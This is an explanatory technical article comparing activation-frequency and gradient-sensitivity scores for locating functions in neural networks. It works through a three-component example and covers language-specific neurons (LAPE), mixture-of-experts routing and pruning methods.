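# Activation-frequency and gradient-sensitivity scores for locating functions in neural networks

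## What the scores measure, with a worked example

Researchers use activation-frequency scores and gradient-sensitivity scores to find which parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. An activation-frequency score is the share of inputs on which a part is active. A gradient-sensitivity score measures how fast the network's output or error changes when a property of that part changes slightly. Both come from interpretability, the study of the internal workings of trained networks, where a single model may contain millions of candidate parts, too many to test by hand. Engineers also use these scores to decide which parts of a model they can delete to reduce the computation it needs. The two kinds of score can rank the same parts in opposite orders, even in a network with only three parts.

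### Neurons, attention heads and experts

A large language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, which its layers revise in turn. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for finding and altering the parts of such models, describes the list as a shared channel that every layer reads from and adds its own result to.

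An attention head carries information between tokens. For each token, it computes weights over that token and the earlier ones, uses them to mix the tokens' contents, and adds the mixture to the token's list of numbers. A neuron works on one token at a time. It multiplies the numbers in the list by its input weights, sums the products, and puts the sum through a simple non-linear function. The result is the neuron's activation. The neuron then multiplies its output weights by the activation and adds them to the list, so a neuron with zero activation adds nothing.

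Neurons are grouped into feed-forward blocks, normally one per layer. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, a layer has many of these blocks, called experts, and a small extra layer called the router. The router picks a few experts for each token and weights their outputs. Because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, some researchers also score learned features, which a separately trained network extracts from the activations. All of these are components, meaning parts that a researcher can score and remove.

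A forward pass is the ordinary use of the model, which computes its activations layer by layer from input to output. A backward pass starts from one chosen number, the target, and works back through the layers, using the chain rule of calculus to compute the derivative of the target with respect to every activation and weight. These derivatives make up the gradient. The target may be the loss, which measures how wrong the prediction was, or the log probability of one particular answer. Training uses the gradient to adjust the weights, but scoring uses it only as a measurement and leaves the weights unchanged.

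To attribute a behaviour to a component is to claim that the component contributes to it. In practice, this means that the behaviour would have been different if the component had been absent or in another state, and the claim has to specify that other state. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) point out in *How Important Is a Neuron?* that all attribution methods rely on some perturbation of the input or the network, and that the baseline defines the perturbation. To localise a function is to make the stronger claim that particular components carry it.

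### Activity, sensitivity and removal

Asking how important a component is can mean asking when it is active, how much a small change in it would matter, or what happens when it is removed.

Activation frequency is the share of tokens or inputs on which the component is active. For some components, "active" needs no threshold. An expert is active on a token if the router selects it. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) studied the OPT family of models, whose neurons use ReLU, a function that turns every negative number into zero, so "active" means non-zero. Most current models use smoother functions, SiLU or GELU, and *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) observes that their activations are not strictly zero. They do cluster near zero, and *Practical activation sparsity for quantized LLMs on personal devices*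 (2025) reports that thresholds calibrated on about 20,000 tokens of text can discard 40 to 50 per cent of activations with little loss in accuracy.

The choice of threshold is therefore part of the score. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) counts a neuron as active whenever its activation exceeds zero, in two models from the Llama family. SiLU returns small negative values for negative sums, so a neuron at −0.2 is inactive under that rule but active under one that requires an absolute value above 0.1. Attention heads are even harder to classify as active or inactive, because a head's weights over the tokens always sum to one and it has no natural off state. Researchers tend to rank heads by where the attention goes and how concentrated it is.

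Activation magnitude, the size of a neuron's activation, differs from frequency. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026), for instance, measures magnitude by averaging the absolute value of each neuron's activation over the tokens of a prompt. A neuron that is weakly active on every token can have the same average magnitude as one that is strongly active on a few, even though their frequencies are very different.

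The gradient of the target with respect to an activation is how much the target would change, per unit, if the activation changed slightly. Researchers can also take the gradient with respect to the component's weights or a gate, which is a multiplier they place on the component's output. The gate equals 1 in the unchanged model and 0 when the component is removed. *SGA-Sparse* (2026), a paper on saving computation by skipping neurons, multiplies activations by a mask of zeros and ones, which amounts to a set of these gates. The paper also follows the common practice of using "gate activation" to mean a signal inside SwiGLU, the feed-forward design of many current models, in which one set of weights produces numbers that scale the output of another. That signal is part of the model and varies with the input, whereas a scoring gate stays at 1 unless a researcher changes it.

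Ablation means removing the component, usually by setting its output to zero or to its average, and running the model again. In *Toward Transparent AI*, Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) give the example of a neuron in an image classifier that responds only to dogs. Removing that neuron should make the classifier worse at recognizing dogs. They say that ablation tests cause and effect, and warn that a gradient explanation is only as good as the local linear approximation it relies on. Zhang and colleagues similarly call magnitude and frequency scores correlational, gradient scores moderate evidence of cause, and interventions such as ablation strong evidence.

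People use the weaker scores because they take less compute. Ablation needs a separate forward pass for each component, while a single backward pass gives the derivatives for all of them. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) examined six language models in which the top 0.1 per cent of neurons numbered between 1,311 and 2,523. Removing every neuron in turn from any one of them would therefore take more than a million runs for a single input.

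### Three components and 100 inputs

Take a network with three components, A, B and C, whose output is the sum of each activation multiplied by a weight:

y = 0.1a + 3b + 10c

Here a, b and c are the activations of A, B and C. The sum has the same form as what the neurons of one feed-forward block add to the list, except that each real neuron has many output weights instead of one. The network runs on 100 inputs. A has an activation of 1 on 90 of them and 0 on the rest. B has an activation of 2 on 5 inputs and 0 on the other 95. C is never active. The scores below use y itself as the target and are averaged over the 100 inputs.

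| Score | A | B | C | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation frequency | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0 | A |
| Gradient with respect to the activation | 0.1 | 3 | 10 | C |
| Gradient with respect to the weight | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | A |
| Activation times gradient | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0 | B |
| Mean effect of removal | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0 | B |

The bottom row is the simplest to check. Removing A lowers y by 0.1 on each of 90 inputs, for a total of 9, or an average of 0.09 over all 100 inputs. Removing B lowers y by 6 on each of 5 inputs, for a total of 30, or an average of 0.30. Removing C doesn't change y. On average, B contributes more than three times as much as A, although it is active one-eighteenth as often. The averaging also affects the comparison, since B contributes sixty times as much as A on an input where both are active.

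Counting puts A first because a count leaves out the weight. A could have a weight of zero and keep its frequency of 0.90.

The bare activation gradient makes the opposite error. In this network it is just the weight, so C ranks first with a score of 10. The score correctly implies that y would rise by 0.1 if C's activation rose by 0.01, but C's activation is zero on all 100 inputs. Components like C are common in some real models. In certain layers of a 66-billion-parameter OPT model, the largest they studied, Voita and colleagues found that more than 70 per cent of neurons never activated on a varied collection of over 20 million tokens. They leave open whether such neurons can never activate or respond only to patterns too rare to appear in the data. Similarly, C's activation is known to be zero only for these 100 inputs.

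The gradient with respect to the weight is less intuitive. If A's weight rises by a small amount, y rises by that amount times A's activation, so the derivative is the activation, and its average is 0.90 for A and 0.10 for B. These are exactly the components' mean activation magnitudes. A score that comes out of a backward pass, and that anyone would file under gradients, has here measured activity and nothing else. (In a deeper network the derivative also contains the response of the later layers, which in this example is 1 for every component.)

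Only the product of activation and gradient matches the effect on y of removing the component, because it multiplies how far the activation is from zero by how much y changes per unit of activation. The derivative of y with respect to a gate on the component equals the same product.

The match is exact because the example is linear. Removal takes an activation from its present value to zero, and if the slope stays constant along the way, slope times distance gives the whole drop. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) states that in any linear model the gradient is the coefficient, and switching a feature off changes the output by the coefficient times the feature's value. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, prove a stronger result for scores on input features. The scores given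 by the product, and by several refinements of it, add up to the effect of removing any group of features if and only if the model behaves linearly. In the example, removing A and B together lowers the average y by 0.39, which is 0.09 plus 0.30. If the output is not linear, the slope can change on the way to zero, and the product becomes an estimate.

Ancona and colleagues give an example in which two investments produce a final capital of 1.05 times the first plus 10 times the second. Someone deciding where to put the next dollar should choose the second, because its gradient is larger. But if the investor put in $100,000 and $1,000, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final capital and the second for $10,000. The gradient alone is useful for deciding how to change the outcome, while multiplying it by the input helps explain the outcome that occurred, which is normally the aim in localisation.

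Dhamdhere and colleagues found a similar pattern in a trained image classifier. They removed filters (the image-network counterpart of neurons) one at a time on 100 images and compared the drop in the predicted label's score with several measures of importance. Activation alone had a correlation of 0.07 with the effect of removal, and activation times gradient had one of 0.92. They discount the second figure because removing filters one at a time is close to computing a gradient in one large step, which favours activation times gradient. This does not explain the low figure for activation alone, though that figure covers only ten filters per image, all of which had already scored highly on a third measure. Activation also doesn't show the direction of a component's effect. A ReLU activation is never negative, but the component's effect on the target can be, so a component with a large activation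 may lower the target.

### Why a score needs a contrast

The table shows which component contributes most to y over the 100 inputs, but it does not connect any component to a behaviour. Suppose the behaviour of interest appears on 10 of the inputs, and A is active on 9 of those 10 and on 81 of the other 90. A's frequency is then 0.90 and its activation-times-gradient score is 0.09 in both groups, so neither score distinguishes the inputs with the behaviour from those without it.

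The table doesn't show how many of B's five active inputs are among the 10 with the behaviour. If all five are, B's activation-times-gradient score is 3.0 on those 10 inputs and 0 on the other 90. If none are, the score is 0 on the 10 and 0.33 on the 90. The overall score is 0.30 in both cases. A contrast score, which is the component's score on inputs that show the behaviour minus its score on comparison inputs, distinguishes them. It is plus 3.0 in the first case and minus 0.33 in the second.

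Language models have components like A. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) treats "always-on neurons", which are active whatever the input, as a separate class when testing whether a group of neurons is enough to produce a behaviour. The tests keep these neurons running with and without the group, so that any difference comes from the group. A plain count of activations over relevant text would rank always-on neurons at or near the top for every behaviour.

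Using a contrast improves the frequency score considerably. With B's active inputs all among the 10, the contrast in frequency is 0.50 for B and 0 for A, so B now ranks ahead of A. The contrast still doesn't account for a component's weight. Suppose a component D is active on the same five inputs as B but has a weight of zero. D gets the same contrast in frequency as B, even though removing D changes nothing.

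Han and colleagues illustrate this point with grammatical minimal pairs, which are two inputs that differ in one respect and call for different answers. For example, "The keys on the table" needs "are", while "The key on the table" needs "is". Many neurons may respond differently to "keys" and "key" without affecting the choice of verb. Their score therefore multiplies the difference between a neuron's activations on the two inputs by the gradient of the target with respect to that activation. The target is the gap between the model's scores for the two answers. A neuron ranks high only if its activation changes with the noun and the choice of verb depends on that activation.

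The paired inputs also provide the baseline for removing a component. In the usual procedure, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes, researchers run a clean input that produces the behaviour and a corrupted one that does not, copy one component's activation from the corrupted run into the clean run, and measure the change in the output. "Without the component" then means "with the activation the component would have had for the other noun". This is a narrower intervention than setting the activation to zero, and it keeps the activation within its normal range.

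The comparison inputs determine what the contrast picks out. If sentences about keys are compared with pages of arithmetic, the components that stand out could be related to grammar, vocabulary, household objects or the absence of digits. Differences in length can also produce misleading scores. Voita and colleagues found neurons in OPT whose activity depends on a token's position in the text and hardly at all on the text's content. If the inputs with the behaviour were longer than the comparison inputs, such neurons could get a contrast score unrelated to the behaviour. Han and colleagues guard against this by requiring both members of a pair to have the same number of tokens.

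They also keep only pairs where the model answers both versions correctly. Without such a check, a researcher may score components on inputs where the behaviour never occurs. The components responsible for the behaviour could then be inactive on all of those inputs and, like C, get zero for frequency, the weight gradient and the product.

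## The case for counting activations

Researchers who count activations assume that a component active mainly on one kind of input is specialised for that input. If a neuron is active on most French tokens and almost no Chinese ones, they infer that the model uses it to process French. An older, related idea is that a component contributes almost nothing if it is almost never active, so engineers can delete it.

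### Origins in pruning

Hu, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Network Trimming*, used activation counts to shrink image classifiers built with ReLU. They defined a neuron's Average Percentage of Zeros as the share of its outputs that are exactly zero over a large set of images, which is one minus its activation frequency. A filter produces an output at each position in an image, and all of these are counted. In VGG-16, a classifier with 16 layers, they found 631 neurons that output zero more than 90 per cent of the time across 50,000 images. The average percentage of zeros in a layer ranged from 31 per cent in the second layer to 93 per cent in the last convolutional layer.

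They argued that a neuron whose output is mostly zero contributes very little to later layers. This holds if the neuron's weights are of ordinary size and its outputs are too when it is active. Component B in the earlier example was rarely active but still contributed the most.

Hu and colleagues deleted the neurons whose percentage of zeros was more than one standard deviation above their layer's average, retrained the network, and repeated the process. The first round on VGG-16 removed 24 of 512 filters in one layer and 619 of 4,096 neurons in another. The share of images with the correct label among the network's top five guesses fell from 88.4 to 85.9 per cent, then rose to 90.3 per cent after retraining. After six rounds the network had fewer than half its original parameters and scored 89.8 per cent.

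Trimming a larger group of layers all at once, however, reduced the score to 46.7 per cent, and retraining brought it back to 89.6. Together, the deleted neurons had been contributing a good deal, but the remaining neurons could learn to make up for the loss. That is good enough for someone who wants a smaller network, but less helpful for localisation, which is about what the trained network uses without retraining.

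### Language activation probability entropy

The best-known use of counting to find specialised neurons is in *Language-Specific Neurons*, by Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024). They drew an analogy with the human brain, where certain areas support language, and proposed that a language model has some regions for particular languages and others for knowledge shared across languages. They introduced language activation probability entropy (LAPE) to find the language-specific regions.

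They run the model on text in one language at a time, using 100 million tokens of Wikipedia per language. For each neuron they record the share of tokens in language k on which its activation is above zero, p(k). They then divide each share by the total over all the languages, so that the results add up to one:

q(k) = p(k) / [p(1) + p(2) + … + p(n)]

The neuron's LAPE score is the entropy of these normalised values, a standard measure of how evenly a quantity is spread:

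LAPE = −[q(1) ln q(1) + q(2) ln q(2) + … + q(n) ln q(n)]

The score is zero if the neuron is active in only one language. Tang and colleagues used seven languages for most of their models, which gives a maximum score of about 1.95 when the neuron is equally active in all seven. They select the neurons with the lowest 1 per cent of scores.

To count as specific to a language, a neuron must also have an activation frequency in that language above a threshold, which they set at the 95th percentile of all the frequencies they measured. In the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, the threshold was 0.515. A neuron that exceeds the threshold in two languages counts as specific to both.

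Four invented neurons show how the score behaves.

| Neuron | Frequency on French | Frequency on Spanish | Frequency on each of five other languages | LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.75 |
| Shared | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 1.03 |
| Unselective | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.95 |
| Rare | 0.006 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.75 |

The selective neuron's frequencies add up to 0.72, so French has a normalised value of 0.60/0.72 = 0.833 and each of the other six languages has 0.0278. French contributes 0.833 × 0.182 = 0.152 to the entropy and the other languages contribute 6 × 0.0278 × 3.58 = 0.597, for a total of 0.75. For the unselective neuron, every normalised value is one-seventh and the entropy is ln 7 = 1.95.

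The rare neuron, which is active on only 6 French tokens in every thousand, gets the same score as the selective one because dividing by the total removes information about overall activity. The minimum-activity threshold is meant to exclude such neurons, but it also excludes neurons that respond to specific features of French. For example, a neuron that responded only to subjunctive verbs could never be active on more than half of all French tokens. LAPE is therefore suited to finding neurons that are active almost throughout a language, and it discards those that are active less often, however strongly they affect the output.

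LAPE uses entropy to compare how often a neuron is active in different languages, and this comparison matters. Tang and colleagues also tried selecting neurons that were active on more than 95 per cent of a language's tokens, without comparing languages. Removing those neurons from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 produced no clear language-specific pattern, as one would expect if many of them were always active. They also tested a version of LAPE that used each neuron's average activation instead of its frequency. This version separated languages less cleanly. For example, removing the neurons it assigned to Indonesian also affected Spanish. Frequency therefore did better than magnitude on this task, but the comparison did not include a gradient score.

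### Switching language neurons off and on

Tang and colleagues tested the selected neurons by setting their activations to zero. They mainly measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Removing one language's neurons mostly raised perplexity in that language, and the pattern appeared in LLaMA-2, BLOOM, OPT, Mistral and Phi-2. They also had the largest LLaMA-2 model answer general questions in six languages, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10.

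LLaMA-2 often answers in English when the question is in another language, so in a further experiment they raised the activations of each language's neurons to their average for that language and checked which language the model used.

| Language | Grade, unchanged model | Grade, random neurons off | Grade, own neurons off | Answers in the right language, unchanged | Answers in the right language, own neurons raised |
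|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 4.30 | 4.18 | 2.46 | 87% | 99% |
| French | 4.19 | 4.22 | 2.50 | 73% | 90% |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 3.35 | 2.01 | 81% | 93% |
| Vietnamese | 3.70 | 3.53 | 2.74 | 60% | 97% |
| Indonesian | 4.16 | 4.42 | 2.84 | 40% | 99% |
| Japanese | 2.86 | 2.99 | 1.84 | 79% | 100% |

Each of these languages had about 5,000 to 6,200 of the model's 2.29 million neurons. Removing so few lowered the grades by 26 to 43 per cent, while removing random neurons made little difference. This is good evidence that counting activations picked out neurons the model uses, but weaker evidence that each group serves only one language. Removing the Spanish neurons lowered the French grade to 2.57, almost as far as removing the French ones did. The Chinese and Japanese groups shared about a quarter of their neurons, and removing either group made the model worse at the other language.

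Later work has mostly confirmed that raising these neurons' activations changes the output language. Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, applied LAPE to 18 languages and to models from the Qwen, Gemma and SeaLLM families. They fixed the selected neurons' activations at high values recorded from text in the target language. In about 92 per cent of cases, the answer in the target language became more likely relative to the same answer in the prompt's language. This figure includes shifts too small to change what the model writes.

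In a harder test, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Language Arithmetics*, asked simple questions in one of 21 languages, turned off that language's neurons, turned on those of another, and checked the language of the reply. Using the neurons with the lowest 5 per cent of LAPE scores, they got Llama-3.1-8B to reply in the intended language 55 per cent of the time when they added the target language's average activations to the existing ones, and 43 per cent when they replaced the existing ones. When they turned off the English neurons, the model sometimes switched to Spanish, French or Russian, but some replies stayed in English. The neurons that LAPE finds clearly affect the choice of language but do not fully control it.

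It is less clear whether raising the activations of a language's neurons makes a model better at that language. Rahmanisa and colleagues found that raising a language's own neurons changed average accuracy on three reasoning and knowledge tests by between −0.8 and +1.3 percentage points, depending on the model and test. Raising another language's neurons lowered accuracy by as much as 7 points. For most pairs of languages, Gurgurov and colleagues saw either no effect or gains of up to 10 to 20 per cent, and the gains were most consistent within a language family. Gurgurov and colleagues added to the activations, while Rahmanisa and colleagues replaced them. This may account for part of the difference, though the two groups also used different models and tests.

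Training the neurons gives another test. In *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Bäumel and colleagues (2026) trained only the weights of the LAPE neurons on each of 12 languages that have relatively little training data. On Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the average score on tests in those languages from 29.6 to 33.0. Training the same number of random neurons raised it to 29.9, and training the whole model lowered it to 11.9. The average on general tests in English stayed at 63 with the LAPE neurons but fell to 59 with random ones.

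Most of the gap between LAPE neurons and random neurons comes from reading comprehension and topic classification, where training random neurons damaged abilities that the model already had. On translation, training random neurons worked nearly as well as training LAPE neurons, and slightly better on one of the four tests. Gurgurov and colleagues also drew the random neurons evenly from all layers, whereas most LAPE neurons are in the later layers. Some of the advantage could therefore come from training later layers, regardless of which neurons are chosen there.

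*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) applied the same measure to learned features instead of neurons. These features are active much less often than neurons, so the original threshold would not work. To qualify, a feature had to be active on more than 10 per cent of a language's tokens and in at least 98 per cent of its text samples, and active less than half as often in every other language. Of about two million features in Llama 3.2 1B, 540 qualified.

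Suppressing a language's features raised perplexity mainly in that language, and affected other languages less than suppressing LAPE neurons did. Strengthening the features made the model write in the language more often, but the text became incoherent at higher strengths. Andrylie and colleagues also identified the language of a text by counting which language's features were active most often. This method was nearly as accurate as fastText, a standard language-identification tool. The same count with neurons did poorly on that model.

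### Routing counts for experts

The same idea applies to the experts in a mixture-of-experts model. On this view, an expert that the router picks mainly for legal text is a legal expert. In *Let the Expert Stick to His Last*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether the router's choices are a good guide to which experts to train.

Activity in DeepSeek-V2-Lite depends heavily on the task. Each layer of the model has 66 experts. Two of them process every token, and the router chooses six more for each token. When Wang and colleagues compared the six most used experts in each layer, two samples from the same task shared nearly all six, while samples from different tasks shared almost none.

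Wang and colleagues score each expert by taking the share of tokens that the router sends to it and dividing by the number of experts picked per token, so that the scores in a layer add up to one. If the router picks six experts per token and sends 30 per cent of tokens to a particular expert, that expert scores 0.05. In each layer, they select the highest-scoring experts until the scores add up to 0.2, which would take four experts scoring 0.05 each. They train the selected experts and freeze everything else. They also tried scoring experts by the average weight that the router gives to their output, instead of by how often they are picked.

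Across eight tests in mathematics, programming and four specialised tasks, the model averaged 33.6 before training. Training the experts chosen by count raised this to 49.4, and choosing them by average router weight raised it slightly more, to 50.2. Training the entire model gave 51.0, and LoRA, a common method that trains small added matrices, gave 44.9. These results show that frequently used experts are a good place to add a skill, but not that the model depends on those experts or that routing frequency is a good guide to which experts to keep.

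Selective pruning, which Pochinkov and Schoots proposed in 2024, is a way to remove an unwanted ability by deleting neurons, and activation frequency is one of the scores researchers can use to choose them. They compare how often each neuron is active on text that shows the ability with how often it is active on other text, then delete the neurons with the highest ratios. This can delete very active neurons, whereas Hu and colleagues deleted neurons that were rarely active on anything.

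### Practical advantages

Counting needs only forward passes. Gradient scores also need a backward pass, which adds computation and requires the computer to keep every layer's activations in memory until the pass reaches them. With counting, the computer can discard the activations right away and store only the running totals. For the largest LLaMA-2 model and seven languages, there are about 16 million totals, one for each neuron in each language.

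Measured activation frequencies also stabilise after relatively little text. If a neuron is active on half of all tokens, the standard error of its measured frequency after 30,000 independent tokens is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30,000), or about 0.003. The true error is larger because real tokens are not independent: neighbouring words share a topic and a style. Even so, Rahmanisa and colleagues worked with 30,000 words per language, and Wang and colleagues found about 131,000 tokens enough to choose experts reliably. Measuring a very rarely active neuron takes far more text, because one that is active on 6 tokens in a thousand would be active only about 180 times in 30,000.

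Counting activations also requires no target, which is useful because "being able to handle Welsh" has no obvious one. Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) chose LAPE for their training experiments partly because it needs only ordinary text in each language, whereas an earlier gradient method for finding translation neurons needed pairs of translated sentences. That requirement is an obstacle for languages with few translations, but it applies only because the method used translation as its target. A gradient method can instead use the loss on ordinary Welsh text. Because a count has no target, it cannot show whether a neuron makes the correct Welsh word more or less likely.

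### Problems with the zero threshold

LAPE treats an activation of 0.01 and one of 10 as the same. It also treats everything at or below zero as inactive, which is right for ReLU but not always for SwiGLU, where a neuron's output is the product of two numbers:

output = SiLU(g) × u

Here g and u are two different weighted sums of the same input. Tang and colleagues count a neuron as active when the first factor, SiLU(g), is above zero, regardless of u. SiLU can fall to about −0.28. If SiLU(g) is −0.2 and u is 5, the neuron counts as inactive although its output is −1.0. If SiLU(g) is 0.01 and u is 1, the neuron counts as active although its output is 0.01, a hundredth of the size.

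Activations cluster near zero, which suggests that neurons counted as "inactive" do not usually send large signals, though how often they do has to be measured. Researchers can also set a threshold on the absolute value of the full output. The problem is largely absent for learned features, because the networks that produce them set most features to exactly zero.

Ignoring the size of activations can still mislead with learned features. Andrylie and colleagues found a feature in Llama 3.2 1B that looked specific to Japanese by activation frequency but responded strongly to parts of Bulgarian words. Someone who looked only at the inputs with the largest activations might have called it a Bulgarian feature.

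LAPE can also miss neurons whose inactivity identifies a language. Suppose a neuron is active on 2 per cent of French tokens and 60 per cent of tokens in each of six other languages. Its inactivity is a good sign that the text is French, and later layers could use that signal. But its entropy is 1.82, close to the maximum of 1.95, so LAPE would class it as unselective.

### Language or script?

French and Chinese text differ in grammar, vocabulary and script, and script is much easier to detect than the other two. A contrast between the languages could reflect any of these differences.

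Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, separated these properties. They converted sentences in languages such as Hindi into Latin letters, keeping the words and their order the same, and used LAPE to select neurons for each version. If the neurons were specific to Hindi as a language, the two selections should have been similar. In Llama-3.2-1B they were almost entirely different. Across the non-Latin languages, the overlap was generally below 0.3 (0 means no shared neurons and 1 means identical sets). The neurons for the converted text did not match the English ones either. Even removing the accent marks from the converted Hindi produced a largely different set.

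Shuffling the words within each sentence, which destroys most of the grammar but keeps the spelling, had much less effect. For languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Korean, the overlap was often above 0.7. Both results held in models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. These larger models could translate the converted text fairly well, so failure to understand it is unlikely to be the main explanation.

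An example from Tang and colleagues fits this finding. When they turned off the neurons for Simplified Chinese, LLaMA-2 answered a Chinese question in a mixture of English and Traditional Chinese characters, so it had lost more of its ability to write the Simplified script than its ability to write Chinese.

Defenders of counting can answer that LAPE's design accounts for part of the result. It selects neurons that are active on a large share of a language's tokens and on few tokens elsewhere. When Hindi is the only language in the comparison that uses its script, a neuron that detects the script qualifies easily, but one that responds to a particular point of Hindi grammar is active too rarely to qualify. Script-independent Hindi neurons could therefore exist without appearing in either selection. The cut-offs also exaggerate small changes, since a neuron whose frequency drops from 0.52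 to 0.51 can leave the set. This could lower the overlap somewhat, but it seems unlikely to make the sets almost completely different.

A second reply is that the neurons affect the model's predictions whatever we call them. Verma and colleagues replaced the activations of neurons that LAPE had selected only for Hindi in its own script. This raised Llama-3-8B's perplexity on Hindi to 7.7 times its normal value. In the smaller Llama model, perplexity fell to about a third of its normal value, which they attribute to the model switching into fluent English. Replacing the activations of neurons selected for both scripts changed the smaller model's perplexity by only about 5 per cent.

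Verma and colleagues conclude that the most important neurons are those selected regardless of surface form. Their word-order experiment supports this. Turning off the neurons selected for both normal and shuffled Hindi multiplied perplexity by 2.8, compared with 1.08 for neurons selected only for normal text. In their script experiment, however, the neurons tied to one script had by far the larger effect. It is therefore safer to say that LAPE finds neurons the model needs to write Hindi in its usual script. The count does not justify calling them "Hindi neurons". To support that claim, a researcher can include text converted to the other script in the comparison and keep only the neurons that pass in both.

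## The case for measuring sensitivity to gates and weights

Researchers who favour gradient scores hold that a component has a function in a behaviour only if changing the component changes the output. A neuron may be active on every French token, but if no later layer uses its activation, it does nothing to produce French. On this view, a score should measure the effect of removing a component, and gradients estimate that effect for every component at once with little computation.

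Mozer and Smolensky argued for measuring sensitivity in *Skeletonization* (1988), when researchers worked with networks of a few dozen neurons. They wanted to compare a network's performance with and without a given neuron, and they gave several reasons why a neuron with large output weights might hardly matter. Its effects on the next layer might cancel out. The neurons it feeds might have small output weights themselves, or might already be at the flat end of their range, where more input changes their output little. Or its activity might be nearly constant, so a fixed number could replace it.

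### The derivative with respect to a gate

Let a be a component's activation on one input, and let T be the target. Suppose a researcher puts a gate g on the component, so that later layers receive g × a instead of a. By the chain rule, the derivative of T with respect to g is a times the derivative of T with respect to whatever the later layers receive. At g = 1 they receive a itself, so

gate sensitivity = a × ∂T/∂a

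This is the activation-times-gradient score from the example with three components, where it matched the effect of removal exactly because the network was linear. In general, the match is only approximate:

T(g = 1) − T(g = 0) ≈ a × ∂T/∂a

This is a first-order estimate, so it uses the slope at one point and ignores how the slope changes. For example, if a is 2 and T is a², the slope is 4 and the gate sensitivity is 8. Removing the component lowers T from 4 to 0, so the estimate is twice the true effect.

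Computing the score requires only a and ∂T/∂a, so the gate doesn't have to be built into the network. An attention head outputs a list of numbers for each token, and one gate multiplies them all. The head's gate sensitivity is therefore the sum, over all tokens and numbers, of each number times the derivative of T with respect to that number.

The gate assumes that removal means setting the output to zero. If removal instead means replacing the activation with its average, ā, the estimate becomes (a − ā) × ∂T/∂a. A neuron whose activation is always 5 scores zero on this version, although it may score highly on the gate version. This is the neuron that Mozer and Smolensky thought a fixed number could replace, and their own gate would not have identified it. (If the replacement is the activation from a paired input, the estimate is known as attribution patching.)

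### The derivative with respect to a weight

A neuron multiplies each of its output weights, v, by its activation and adds the result to one entry in the token's list of numbers. If r is the derivative of T with respect to that entry, then

∂T/∂v = a × r

The weight v doesn't appear on the right-hand side. All the neurons in a feed-forward block write to the same list, so they share values of r on a given token. Ranking them by the size of their output-weight gradients on that token therefore gives the same order as ranking them by absolute activation. The bare weight gradient measures activity here, as it did for components A, B and C.

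Multiplying by the weight corrects this. For one output weight, v × ∂T/∂v = a × v × r. The sum of v × r over all the neuron's output weights is ∂T/∂a, because the activation affects the target only through those weights. The products v × ∂T/∂v therefore add up to a × ∂T/∂a, the gate sensitivity. In the earlier example, components A and B had weight gradients of 0.90 and 0.10. Multiplying by their weights, 0.1 and 3, gives 0.09 and 0.30, the true effects of removing them.

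The link between weights and gates also creates a problem when the target is the training loss. Once training can no longer lower the loss, the average gradient is zero for every weight, so the average gate sensitivity on the training data is also zero, for important and unimportant neurons alike. Reed and Marks (1999) explain in the textbook *Neural Smithing* that the pruning method optimal brain damage uses second derivatives for this reason. It scores a weight by half its square times the curvature of the loss, which measures how steeply the loss rises on either side of the minimum. Training usually stops before the gradient vanishes entirely, so in practice the average is small and noisy. Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing a different target or by taking absolute values before they average.

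### Absolute values and averages

Suppose removing a component would raise the loss by 2 on half of the inputs and lower it by 2 on the other half. Its signed gate sensitivities average to zero, which correctly estimates the change in average loss but hides the fact that the component affects every prediction. Taking the absolute value on each input before averaging gives 2.

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, score attention heads by taking the absolute value for each example before averaging, a step they call "crucial". Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, instead compute the gradient of the average loss over a batch and then take its absolute value, so opposite effects on different examples cancel out. *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025), a paper on removing attention heads, gives another reason for taking absolute values first. The sum of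 the resulting scores is an upper bound on the first-order part of the loss increase from removing several heads together.

With absolute values, however, small effects in random directions no longer average out. The component above scores 2, while one whose removal would raise the loss by 1 on every input scores only 1, even though removing the second would do more harm overall. Absolute values also discard the direction of an effect, so a neuron that suppresses French can rank as high as one that produces it. To tell them apart, a researcher has to keep the sign.

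Some cancellation remains even when the absolute value comes first. One gate covers a head's output at every token, so the head's effects at different tokens are summed before the absolute value is taken. A head that helps early in a sentence and does equal harm later would still score zero.

### Three decades of pruning

Mozer and Smolensky derived the gate score to avoid a separate pass through the training data for each neuron. They trained a network, estimated the relevance of each neuron from the derivative of the error with respect to its gate, removed the least relevant neuron, and repeated the process. In one test the network had to tell eastbound toy trains from westbound ones using seven features, of which two were enough. The procedure left a sufficient pair in all 100 runs, whereas random removal would be expected to do so in 9.5 per cent of runs.

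The size of the estimates was less reliable. In another test, only one of four inputs was needed. Removing it raised the error by 5.36, but the gradient-based estimate was only 0.46. Both figures were close to zero for the other three inputs, so the estimates still identified the right input.

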